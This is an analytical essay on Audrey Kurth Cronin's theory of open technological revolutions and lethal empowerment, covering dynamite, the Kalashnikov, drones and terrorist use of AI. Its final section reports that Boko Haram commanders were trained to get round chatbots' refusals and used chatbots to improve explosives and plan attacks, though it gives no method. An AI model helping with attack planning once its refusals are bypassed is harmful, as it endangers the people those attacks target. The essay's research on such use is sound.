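# Audrey Kurth Cronin on open technologies, AI and armed non-state actors

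## Who Cronin is and how open technological revolutions differ from closed ones

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American political scientist and historian of terrorism. She directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, which studies how new technologies affect war and security, and is known mainly for two books. *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) is a comparative study of how terrorist campaigns end. In *Power to the People* (2020), she argues that cheap commercial technology, from small drones to AI, is giving armed non-state actors (terrorists, insurgents, militias and lone individuals) means of violence that used to belong to governments.

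Cronin came to the study of terrorism through Russia rather than the Middle East. In *The Good Fight*, an interview with the Association of Marshall Scholars, she recalls that she lived in the American embassy in Moscow as a teenager, when her father was naval attaché there, and that at Princeton she studied the revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 she became the terrorism specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, where her first public report was on the anthrax attacks. War on the Rocks' profile *Audrey Kurth Cronin* lists her next posts as a research programme at Oxford on the changing character of war (2005–07) and the core strategy course at the US National War College (2007–11). She later taught at George Mason University and American University, and moved to Carnegie Mellon in January 2023.

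For *How Terrorism Ends*, Cronin examined 457 groups and found six patterns in how they end. The government captures or kills the leader, negotiates, or crushes the group by force, or the group wins, fails, or turns to insurgency or crime. *Power to the People* grew out of her doubts about the view, held by most experts, that terrorists are conservative and stick to guns and bombs. Good data on terrorism went back only to about 1970, and Cronin suspected that those decades were unusual, so she spent ten years collecting data on a longer period. She describes the book's origins in Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-14*, an exchange with reviewers of the book, where she also restates the book's main question: "How and why do non-state actors innovate differently from state actors?"

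The book has three parts. "Theory" covers how armies, violent groups and violent individuals innovate. "History" follows two weapons, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, from their inventors to the people who took them up. "Convergence" covers social media, drones, 3D printing and autonomous systems. The political scientist Deborah Avant objected in the roundtable that this plan leaves out the harm states do with the same technologies, and that Cronin tends to treat state power as the remedy for disorder. Cronin replied that the book describes plenty of state abuses but that assessing them is not its purpose. That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but it does mean that the book is a poor guide to whether a given technology helps rebels more than it helps the governments they fight.

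### What makes a technology open or closed

Cronin calls a technological revolution closed when states or scientific elites control access to the main new technologies, and open when the public can buy, use, alter and combine them. Her most complete short account of this distinction is *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), an article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

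Closed and open technological revolutions differ first in who funds them. Governments paid for nuclear weapons, battleships and jet fighters through long programmes in which contractors built to requirements set by the armed forces. The technology improved in small steps, such as a better guided bomb or a stealthier aircraft, and costs climbed. Today's digital technologies are funded by companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which want as many users as they can get and so make their products cheap and easy to use.

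Whether a technology is open or closed affects who can use it. Governments guard a closed technology with secret programmes, security clearances, copyrights and patents, and most people lack the expertise to use it anyway. Someone can steer a drone with a smartphone without a clearance or any understanding of how either device works. Cronin includes patents among the barriers around closed technologies, but Nobel patented dynamite and Marconi patented the radio, and these are two of her main examples of open invention. Imitators of Nobel brought out rival mixtures, and the number of varieties reached 125. Secrecy and difficulty seem to keep a technology closed much more than legal ownership does.

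Cronin also uses different verbs for how the two kinds of technology spread. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "proliferate", and governments track them, while open technologies "diffuse" through sales and imitation, as telegraphs, railways and cars did. She takes the second term from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations catch on. A government worried about proliferation can watch a few suppliers and put pressure on a few buyers, but a product sold in every electronics shop has too many suppliers and buyers for that.

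Open and closed revolutions also differ in who finds new uses for a technology. Defence analysts call a technology with one military and one civilian application "dual use". Cronin prefers "multiuse". In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a post for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, she lists four kinds of user: professionals, "prosumers" (amateurs who work at a near-professional level), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. All of them tinker and combine technologies in ways the makers never planned. In 2019, for instance, protesters in Hong Kong used shortwave radios alongside their smartphones. Cronin calls such a combination a cluster.

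T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer who writes on future warfare, illustrates the difference with two battlefield cases. In his review of the book, which History News Network excerpted as *Terror and Technology, From Dynamite to Drones*, he recalls the Afghan fighters who shot down three Soviet helicopters in 1986 with Stinger missiles, which came out of a closed, government-run system of weapons development. In Mogadishu in October 1993, Somali clansmen used mobile phones, which had not been designed for war, and handheld radios to call out whole neighbourhoods against an American raid, and the American command had not expected it.

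Cronin draws her starkest contrast between the Manhattan Project, the secret government programme that produced the atomic bomb in 1945, and the development of machine learning, which private companies lead. Oppenheimer and Fermi left their universities for a government laboratory because the most advanced work in their field was there. When the Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Cronin wrote, firms such as Microsoft already had a ten-year lead in computing power, storage and data. Google opened an AI centre in Beijing in 2017 and announced that "the science of AI has no borders". Nobody at Los Alamos could have published such a statement about physics.

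Cronin reports that worldwide spending on AI research would reach $35.8 billion in 2019, but the forecast she cites, from the market analysts International Data Corporation, is for spending on AI systems, a broader category. The correction doesn't affect her point, which is about who runs the work and who may see it. But open work is not necessarily cheap, which matters for the case of AI below.

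### Why Cronin looks to the nineteenth century

Most histories of war and technology describe centralisation, with great powers controlling ever more destructive machines, up to the hydrogen bomb. Cronin accepts this account of much of the twentieth century. She notes exceptions, such as the private contractors who fought Europe's wars in the seventeenth century, and argues that the Cold War left American strategists with outdated habits of thought.

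She dates the change to 1993. That February, the Clinton administration published a plan to build economic growth on technology, and research money and tax incentives moved from defence to civilian industry. Most of the technologies were older, and taxpayers had funded them. ARPANET, a military research network, became the internet. Google's founders developed their search engine with help from a National Science Foundation grant, and Cronin traces all the major components of the smartphone to government programmes. In the same decade, American military thinkers predicted that information technology would give the United States a transparent, controllable battlefield, but they assumed a monopoly on technology that their own government was making widely available.

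American policy in the 1990s seems to have sped up and widened an opening of technology that had already begun. Cronin herself mentions hobbyists who customised their Apple I and Apple II computers, which went on sale in 1976 and 1977. The Somali fighters in Hammes's example had mobile phones only eight months after the Clinton plan appeared, too soon for the plan to be the cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports the broader claim that states chose this opening. It argues that states fostered the shift to private firms through selective deregulation and by outsourcing technology development, and that armed forces now rely on digital infrastructure which those firms manage and sometimes dominate.

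Cronin considers the period from the 1860s to 1914 a better guide than the twentieth century. There was no clear boundary then between amateur and professional science. New magazines explained discoveries to a public that had recently learned to read, and people could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware shop or by post. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind the family home in Stockholm before he patented dynamite in 1867. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic in Bologna, and the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, designed their aeroplane in a home workshop in Ohio. Cronin puts the cost of each invention at under $1,000. No government programme produced any of the three, but all became essential to armies.

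Anarchists and other revolutionaries took up dynamite decades before the First World War, and telegraph cables and mass-market newspapers spread news of their attacks around the world. Governments, meanwhile, were watching each other. Cronin compares the Anglo-German race to build Dreadnought battleships with today's competition between the United States and China over AI. In her view, both rivalries are real but draw attention away from what civilians are inventing. The European powers went to war in 1914 without understanding what steel, petroleum, machine tools and high explosives would do in combination, and they learned by trial and error, with cataclysmic results.

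The precedent fits the people who adapt technologies better than it fits the inventors. A student who builds a drone from purchased parts in 2020 is doing much what an enthusiast did with a wiring kit in 1890. But by Cronin's own account, the internet and the smartphone came out of decades of state-funded research, so today's tinkerers are working with things that a closed system made first. Captain Matthew Ormsbee of the US Air Force raises a different difficulty in his Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *Power to the People*. Dynamite existed to blow things up, he writes, and it is "a significant leap" from there to social media or 3D printing. His objection counts against any forecast that the new tools will cause deaths on dynamite's scale. It doesn't affect the distinction between open and closed technologies, which concerns access rather than danger.

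Cronin concludes from this history that the United States has been preparing for surprise from the wrong direction. The Pentagon's "Third Offset" programme sought to regain an advantage over rivals through military robotics and human-machine teams, much as nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions had offset Soviet numbers. Cronin calls the programme admirable but says it rests on the wrong analogy, since the decisive advances may now come from companies that were not thinking about war and that sell to everyone. The next big thing in warfare, she suggests, could be "a bunch of little things used by ordinary people in new ways". She advises adapting to commercial innovation, because an army cannot out-invent a whole commercial economy.

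Open technologies can also help governments. In *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation Are the Key to Ukraine's Strategic Resilience* (2023), Cronin credits Ukraine's survival in large part to private technology companies and to the new uses Ukrainians found for accessible technologies. She had earlier described the spread of such technologies mainly as a danger to states.

### Mixed cases, and the problem of AI

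Cronin usually writes of open and closed periods, and says innovation was "mainly" closed in the twentieth century and is "mainly" open now. She needs the word "mainly" because navies built the Dreadnoughts, which were as closed as any technology could be, at the height of her open period. The labels cause problems when readers apply them to single inventions, as Cronin's argument encourages them to do.

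The Kalashnikov is hard to classify as open or closed. Soviet designers developed it in secret, and the army kept it from allies for years before Moscow began to distribute it and factories in other countries copied it. Boyd Brown, one of the roundtable's reviewers, classes the rifle as a closed innovation, as does Stiles (2023) in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*. In the same roundtable, Avant lists it with dynamite as an open one, and the historian Randall Law's introduction says that both weapons emerged from open revolutions. These readers of Cronin's book disagree because the rifle was closed when its designers made it but open by the time guerrillas carried it.

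A company can also sell a technology openly and still monitor or control its use. Jennifer Spindel, another of the reviewers, notes that drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch, whereas Nobel collected no information on the people who used his dynamite. Cronin makes a related point about what she calls the "new feudalism", in which customers buy a device but the company keeps the software that makes it run. She presents this as a threat to consumers, but it equally gives companies a means of control that no seller of explosives had in 1880. This weakens the inference from "anyone can buy it" to "no one can restrain it".

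Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, combines all of these complications. Cronin came close to saying so in *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI* (2023), a column for Fox News. She wrote that a few companies control cutting-edge models because computing power is so expensive, but she also warned that "accessible large language models" could help people write malicious software or design toxins. She did not say in the column whether such a technology is open or closed.

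Cronin's criteria give mixed results when applied to AI models. Private companies fund the models, as in an open revolution, but the sums (Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 alone) are closer to the cost of a weapons programme than to that of Marconi's attic experiments. Only a handful of organisations can build a frontier model, so in that respect the technology is expensive, rare and difficult, the words Cronin uses for closed systems. Using a model is more open, since anyone with an account can query it and find purposes its developers did not foresee. The developer can still monitor what customers do and refuse or expel them, as DJI could with its drones.

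That last form of control disappears with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run or alter without the developer. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* contrasts leading American models, which companies mostly serve from their own computers, with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's, which users can customise and run on their own machines. The Chinese models generally trail the best American ones in ability but have caught up in adoption. An ability may therefore begin inside one company, pass to paying customers, and later appear in a downloadable file that nobody can withdraw. The stage an AI system has reached matters because a government can still regulate a company that runs a model, but has no hold over copies that users have downloaded.

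Governments have not settled on treating AI as either an open or a closed technology. A column in DT Next, *Risk and reward*, describes the United States as behaving as if frontier models could be equivalent to nuclear weapons. Yet CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that the American and Chinese national plans for AI both call for open models, which was a change of course for the United States. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, worries about "the proliferation of open source". In Cronin's terms, "proliferation" is the wrong word for the spread of a file anyone can copy, though it would suit the spread of the capacity to train such models.

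## Why some weapons spread: dynamite, the Kalashnikov and the theory of lethal empowerment

In an open technological revolution, people can buy and alter thousands of inventions, but armed non-state actors ignore nearly all of them. Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment is meant to predict which ones they will adopt for political violence. As Jennifer Spindel notes in her review in Law and colleagues, Cronin thinks most revolutions in warfare came from social changes that affected "who used weaponry, where, why, and how". Cronin does not claim that a weapon dictates how people fight.

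### The criteria

Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, gives the fullest list of the features that Cronin thinks violent groups look for. The technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective and useful in many settings. It also belongs to a cluster of technologies that magnify its effects, has symbolic power, and can be used in unexpected ways. Ormsbee includes one more feature, that the technology is no longer cutting-edge.

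Access, price and simplicity determine how many people could use a weapon. If it needs a trained crew, only an organisation that can recruit and train one will have it. Age also matters because, as Stiles explains, violent groups cannot afford to develop complex technology, so they buy it, steal it or find new uses for things that have existed for years. A weapon that is easy to carry and hide lets attackers choose the time and place of an attack. It also has to do enough damage to be worth the risk.

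Other criteria have more to do with how a technology spreads. A technology with many peaceful uses has many makers and sellers, and whole industries will oppose restrictions on it. Other technologies in the same cluster can supply what a weapon lacks, as newspapers did when they carried news of a local explosion around the world. A weapon that is a powerful symbol brings publicity and recruits, and one used in an unexpected way catches defenders unprepared.

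A technology with these features does not have to be better than what governments own. In her post for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Cronin names three functions that used to require a national army: mobilising people for violence, projecting power over a distance (which she calls "reach"), and integrating complex systems. She argues that individuals and small groups can now perform all three well enough to have a political effect.

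Deborah Avant traces the theory to the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of disruptive innovation. Christensen asked why well-run companies lose their markets to products that are worse at first. Makers of large computer disk drives, for example, neglected smaller ones because their best customers wanted more storage. Small drives sold to other buyers, who cared about size and price, and improved until they took over the main market as well. In Cronin's version, the established companies are armies, which judge weapons by range, power and accuracy and overlook those that are merely good enough. The parallel is limited because Christensen's newcomers eventually take the established companies' customers, whereas the dynamite-throwers replaced no army, and the Kalashnikov came from one of the largest armies in the world.

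### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel wanted an explosive stronger than gunpowder and safer to handle than nitroglycerine for use in mines, railways and other construction. He patented dynamite in 1867, and Cronin calls it the first "widely accessible, commoditized, inexpensive, and highly portable high explosive" (quoted in Benda, 2025). It sold for 36 cents a pound in Oregon.

Nobel built his own factories around the world and held patents, but imitators still entered the market. Governments were reluctant to restrict a product that railways and mines depended on, even after a series of accidents and attacks. Armies were not very interested because they wanted long-range artillery, and dynamite was too violent and unstable to fire from a gun. This left the development of small bombs to groups such as Narodnaya Volya (People's Will), the Russian revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881,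 and Clan na Gael, an Irish republican organisation in the United States. According to Hammes, the attacks kept surprising the authorities because government experts had not managed to make such weapons themselves.

Newspapers also did much to spread dynamite attacks. Graphic stories about "dynamitings" helped build the newspaper empires of Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst, and anarchists published their own papers and pamphlets. Hammes describes a loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings with better tactics. Ormsbee reports bombings in 52 countries, and Cronin puts the number of civilians killed or injured in the thousands.

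In her reply to the roundtable, Cronin says the book examines why ballistite, guncotton and gelignite did not catch on as dynamite did. Her criteria suggest some reasons. Ballistite, another of Nobel's inventions, was a propellant, so it was most useful to people who owned guns. Guncotton was older than dynamite, but explosions had destroyed several of the early factories and given it a bad reputation. Gelignite is harder to explain, because it was powerful, portable and fairly safe. But Nobel invented it in 1875, when dynamite already had factories, dealers and a famous name. Dynamite seems to have owed part of its success to this head start, which is not among Cronin's criteria.

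Cronin also says that dynamite "set off" the first global wave of modern terrorism, but it probably did more to shape and spread the violence than to start it. She dates "propaganda of the deed", the doctrine that violent acts spread revolutionary ideas better than words do, to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before Nobel patented dynamite. Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw bombs at Napoleon III's carriage in 1858. In France the worst anarchist attacks came only in the 1890s, after dynamite had been on sale for more than twenty years. *No one is safe*, a history of that episode, connects them with recession, the exploitation of workers and the radical magazines that unemployed young men were reading. Anarchists also killed without explosives. One stabbed President Carnot of France in 1894, and others shot King Umberto I of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley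 in 1901.

The phrase "anarchist wave" can also mislead. Jensen (2009) points out in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* that British officials and newspapers before the First World War called Indian nationalist bombers anarchists, although anarchism had little influence on them. This is evidence against a single worldwide movement, but it supports Cronin's argument. If groups with quite different aims chose the same weapon, its advantages explain the choice better than ideology does.

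### What the bombing data can show

For the book, Cronin and a team of graduate students compiled two databases on political violence and innovation, which she has published on her website. Hammes reports that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles reports a similar finding for Europe, with a distance of 200 miles.

The finding is consistent with attackers using dynamite made and sold nearby, as the theory would predict, but it means little without knowing what share of the population lived within the same 150 miles. A circle of that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales combined, and a few such circles would take in much of industrial Europe. If 85% of city-dwellers lived inside them, for example, finding 90% of the bombings there would hardly be surprising. Factories, mines and railway works also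 tended to be in the same regions, where labour disputes were bitter, and the big cities had both the radicals and the newspapers that reported what they did.

It would help to compare bombings in a district before and after a factory opened there, and to check whether shootings and stabbings by the same movements were just as close to the factories. If the shootings and stabbings were just as close, the factories would be a sign of industrial society in general rather than a source of weapons.

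The contrast between Europe and the United States is more informative, because a law can make dynamite harder to get without changing where the factories and mines are. European governments regulated explosives, and Hammes says bombings fell as a result. The United States did not, and in 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago. Hammes counts 216 American bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934. Yet European governments also began to share police work and intelligence, which Stiles says Cronin considers essential to their success, and Hammes thinks American bombings stopped when the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. Access to dynamite clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

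### The Kalashnikov

Stalin kept the Kalashnikov secret because he believed it gave his army a distinct advantage. He did not supply it even to the North Koreans, whom he was arming in the Korean War. Soviet troops first used it in 1953, against an uprising in East Berlin. Three years later, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent holding one.

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, saw that the rifle could win influence. Unlike the rouble, the Kalashnikov had value abroad, and Cronin calls it "a form of global Soviet currency". China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon producing it, and Yugoslavia reverse-engineered its own version from finished rifles. With so many factories, large numbers reached legal and illegal markets, and some rebels used the gun against the governments that had made it.

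The Kalashnikov suited untrained fighters. It was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles, its parts were interchangeable, and a conscript could quickly learn to take it apart. George Lucas, reviewing Cronin's book in *Science*, wrote that purists ridiculed the gun for its "clunky inaccuracy" but that it was cheap, easy to operate and extremely durable (quoted in Simanaitis, *On Deadly Accessible Technology*). At close range, according to Hammes, it made small rebel units at least equal to government troops, and the rebels usually chose when to start shooting. It also became a symbol, appearing on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah and the coats of arms of Zimbabwe and East Timor.

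Cronin's evidence for the rifle's effect on wars is a comparison of how often rebels won before and after 1950. Brown quotes her as writing, citing the Correlates of War Project (a large academic collection of data on wars), that they won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. The figures almost certainly come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who drew mainly on that project's data. His *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers wars up to 1998. His later book of the same title, which runs a little further, also gives 34.9% for the earlier period but 51.2% for the later one.

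Both versions give the percentage of wars won by the weaker side, which was not always a rebel group. Arreguín-Toft looked at wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the result for the stronger side because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side still had at least five times the power of the weaker. Many of these were colonial wars or insurgencies, but others were wars between states.

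| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

Based on the book's percentages and war totals for each period, the rise that Cronin connects with the Kalashnikov amounts to seven more victories for the weaker side in 43 wars, few enough that chance is a serious possibility. The longer trend is more reliable, but it began in the nineteenth century. The weaker side's share of victories grew by about 14 percentage points between the second and third periods, before the rifle existed, and by about 16 between the third and fourth.

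Cronin says that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the change, but that its growing availability "seems to be an important element" which scholars often overlook. Arreguín-Toft does consider the spread of modern small arms as one of several rival explanations, along with nationalism and the growing number of democracies among the strong. He prefers an explanation based on strategy, in which strong states tend to lose when their approach does not suit the opponent, for instance when they attack guerrillas as though they were a conventional army. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft (2005) describes this result as "independent of regime type and weapons technology". In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blame the mechanisation of state armies after the First World War, which made it harder for soldiers to gather information from local people.

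Kalashnikovs also often came with Soviet or Chinese money, training and diplomatic support, so such percentages can't separate the effect of the rifle from that of the patron who sent it. Cronin's argument that rebels preferred the Kalashnikov to other guns is much better supported than the suggestion that it won them wars.

### The choice of cases

Avant asks why the book is about these two weapons and not others, such as other small arms. Cronin replies that it does discuss Colt's revolver, the Winchester rifle and many other guns, but that no other firearm has had a comparable effect on political violence. She puts deaths from Kalashnikovs at a quarter of a million a year, an estimate from a 2006 newspaper article by the journalist Larry Kahaner, and says there are five to ten times as many Kalashnikovs as American M-16s. She writes that the book was never meant to be a "randomized examination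 of all lethal technologies".

This is a good reason to study the two weapons, but not to base a forecast on them, because the features they share may also be found in many weapons that never spread. The M-16 would be a useful comparison. If it spread less than the Kalashnikov because it was less durable, that supports the theory. But if the main reason was that the Soviet Union and its allies gave rifles away more freely than the United States did, the explanation is Soviet foreign policy.

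Randall Law regrets that Cronin relies on the political scientist David Rapoport's "four waves" of terrorism: anarchist, anti-colonial, radical left and religious. Bantman's *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* records that Rapoport set out the model in a 2004 volume Cronin co-edited. Law objects that the model barely mentions the origins of terrorism in the French Revolution and omits the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, which the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and public officials waged against Black Americans after the Civil War. Cronin did not answer this in the roundtable. Law considers his objection a quibble, since her framework does not need the waves, but the omission may be more serious. White supremacists relied on ropes, fire, ordinary guns and the complicity of officials. If the largest campaign of the dynamite age made little use of dynamite, new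 technology cannot be what mainly determines how much terrorism there is.

Spindel objects that the focus on jihadists distracts from more general lessons, and Cronin accepts the objection. She explains that she wrote the book during the war in Syria, when Islamic State was using social media and small armed drones more inventively than any other terrorist group. She adds that the book covers right-wing extremists too, and that she organised it by technology rather than ideology. The bias does little harm to the theory, but anyone who treats Islamic State as typical will expect other groups to innovate faster than they do.

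### Prediction or description

Cronin wants to anticipate which weapons will spread, and her criteria would have done this better for dynamite than for the Kalashnikov. Dynamite is the theory's best case, because an analyst in 1870 who knew only its price, portability, ease of use and popularity with industry would have had good reason to worry. An analyst in 1950 would have dismissed the Kalashnikov because it was secret, new and unavailable outside the Soviet army. It became accessible because Soviet leaders changed their minds, which no one could have predicted from the rifle's features.

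Some of the criteria can be judged only in hindsight. Nobody could have called the Kalashnikov a revolutionary symbol before revolutionaries carried it, and an unexpected use is by definition one that people have not yet thought of. Spindel also questions whether newer technologies have symbolic power, since smartphones are too common for a fighter to make a statement by holding one up, as he could with a rifle. If such devices spread among terrorists anyway, symbolic power can't be a requirement for a technology to spread.

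Cronin's two cases do not show which criteria a technology must meet to spread. The Kalashnikov spread even though it has almost no peaceful use and is hard to hide under a coat, and even though most people who adopted it used it as its designers intended. Without weights for the criteria, or a minimum number that a technology must meet, the theory can be made to fit almost any outcome. The same criteria also describe many popular products that nobody uses as weapons.

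The theory gives no timetable either. Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021) tries to provide one for consumer technologies, with a four-stage curve in which violent groups usually fail or do badly at first and then improve with repeated attempts. The curve is useful alongside Cronin's list because it gives analysts a reason not to dismiss a technology when the first attacks go wrong. But it has a similar weakness, because a failed attack gives little indication of whether the group will improve or give up.

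For now, the theory is most useful for deciding what to watch. It explains well why terrorists and rebels often prefer a cheap, sturdy weapon to a better one, and it directs attention to shops and factories as well as arsenals. It cannot predict when a group will adopt a technology or how many people will die. To test the theory properly, researchers would score a range of technologies before anyone had used them for violence, including some that seemed unlikely to spread, and then wait to see which ones spread. Cronin has done part of this by publishing forecasts. The chapter on autonomy in *Power to the People* has a section called "The Predictions of Lethal Empowerment Theory" and later discusses self-driving truck bombs, hijacked household devices and swarms of small robots.

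## Drones, autonomy and AI: Cronin's forecast and the evidence up to 2026

Cronin's forecasts start from three functions that she says once required an army: mobilisation, reach and systems integration. Her clearest example of mobilisation is Islamic State, which recruited more than 40,000 people worldwide through social media, according to Boyd Brown's summary of her book in Law and colleagues. But recruiting could be slow. Cronin describes a young woman, "Alex", and an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day with her on Skype. Jennifer Spindel cites the case as a reason to doubt that digital technology will sharply increase the number of recruits. The case also shows how much labour a chatbot could save if it could do the recruiter's job.

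Small drones extended Islamic State's reach. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study by Broekaert and Clarke that draws on Cronin's theory, lists what earlier researchers found new about the group's drones. Islamic State used them as flying artillery and as spotters for other weapons, filmed from them for propaganda, and built the programme without a state sponsor. The last point matters most for Cronin's theory, because a group that gets its drones from a government depends on that government for its reach. This weakens one of Brown's examples, the 2019 attack on Saudi oil installations. He attributes it to Yemen's Houthis, but they had Iranian backing, and the United States blamed Iran for the strike.

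As an example of systems integration, Cronin's book describes students at the University of Virginia who 3D-printed a drone and used an ordinary Android phone to navigate it, for less than $2,500. The students had no enemy trying to stop them, so the example shows what amateurs can build but not what an armed group can do under pressure.

The use of drones by terrorists supports Cronin's approach. The terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits that he and many colleagues dismissed early warnings about drones. They expected terrorists to try to copy the Predator, a large American military drone, and assumed that American air power would shoot the copies down. Islamic State instead adapted small drones. Cronin's criteria would have led an analyst to look at the drones sold to hobbyists.

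### Open assassination

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who commanded the Quds Force, as he left Baghdad airport. Cronin (2020) argued in *The Age of Open Assassination* that the strike undermined a norm against assassination that had protected the United States. She wrote that assassination has always suited weak states, and that strong states began to outlaw it in the eighteenth century partly for their own safety. Governments kept killing people, but they did it secretly and denied it, which preserved the norm. The United States had now openly killed a senior official of a country it was not at war with. Meanwhile, facial recognition, smartphones, quadcopters and stolen personal data were making it easier for minor powers and armed groups to find and kill a particular person. In Cronin's view, the United States had lost its monopoly on precision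 targeting.

Cronin's evidence is stronger on the weakening norm against assassination than on the technology. Governments, chiefly Russia and North Korea, carried out the recent attacks she lists on allied territory or in well-guarded public places. In the best-known cases the killers used polonium or a nerve agent, which are among the most closed weapons, and none of the cases involved a quadcopter or facial recognition. The attacks suggest that governments feared the consequences less than before. Her claim that cheap technology would spread assassination to armed non-state actors was still a forecast.

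### What Cronin expected of AI

Cronin's forecast about AI itself was cautious. According to Spindel's summary of the book, she thought armed non-state actors were unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence", but were already using autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and would continue to. In her 2021 reply to reviewers, she likewise expected terrorists to make more use of small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems, and did not list AI separately.

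If "full" means a machine with the whole range of human abilities, the forecast has not yet had a real test. If it means the most advanced AI on the market, the forecast was out of date by the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

Cronin had changed her emphasis by 2023, when she warned in her Fox News column about what people might do with large language models. Her later remarks on AI mostly concern other subjects. She told CMU News in July 2025 that building energy supplies for AI offered a chance to protect infrastructure against cyberattack, and in her interview with the Association of Marshall Scholars she mentioned that machine learning helps intelligence agencies. Her Carnegie Mellon biography lists AI, robotics and biotechnology as accessible innovations that strengthen non-state actors. None of these statements revises the forecast in any detail.

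The evidence up to 2026 is nearly the reverse of what Cronin expected. Armed groups and their supporters use chatbots but still rarely use autonomous weapons. Broekaert and Clarke report that no terrorist has yet used a self-driving car to deliver explosives, and they found no clear evidence that Islamic State has fully autonomous drones. Two researchers suspect that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has used open-source AI to modify its drones, but Broekaert and Clarke want more proof. The semi-autonomous part of Cronin's forecast did come true, but it was easy to fulfil because ordinary commercial drones already steady themselves in the air.

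The evidence supports Cronin's theory better than her forecast. She expected advanced AI to stay closed, but companies sold it to the public, and violent groups then used it in the way her theory predicts for cheap, accessible tools.

### Propagandists and commanders

Broekaert and Clarke searched in five languages through the channels on Islamic State's main Rocket.Chat server, a chat platform, but not through its private chats. They found that supporters took up AI before the group's official media endorsed it. Supporters began to post AI-generated images around 2023, and in August of that year an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin made with AI. Others asked whether a believer could use tools that unbelievers had trained. In later videos, supporters blurred the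 AI newsreader's face, apparently because of a religious ban on making images of living beings.

Islamic State issued guidance on AI in June 2025 in *Voice of Khorasan*, the magazine of its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The editors called AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the phrase. Some researchers attribute the withdrawal to ridicule from other jihadists. Most of the advice was banal, covering privacy, translation and the use of chatbots to find business ideas, such as a modest-fashion label. It did not discuss planning attacks. Some supporters on the server asked chatbots about explosives and cyberattacks, but Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether those supporters got anything useful. They also found little evidence that AI propaganda had brought the group a larger audience or more recruits.

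They also apply Cronin's criteria to the New Orleans attack of New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by Islamic State scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and later drove a rented electric truck into the crowd. The criteria explain why he had the glasses and the truck, since any consumer could get them. But terrorists had been driving vehicles into crowds for years, and the glasses probably didn't make this attack deadlier.

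The two main factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, seem to have gone much further. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other chatbots to identify captured equipment, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, trained selected commanders and taught them to get round the chatbots' refusals. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 men where it had once sent 200.

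Former fighters' accounts are weak evidence of how well the advice worked, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened. The fighters' accounts of how their own organisation was run are much more reliable, and members of two rival factions described this similarly.

Broekaert and Clarke's method would probably have missed this, because the AI units worked in camps and ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots. Researchers who study terrorists online mostly encounter propagandists, so the common finding that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda partly reflects where the researchers looked.

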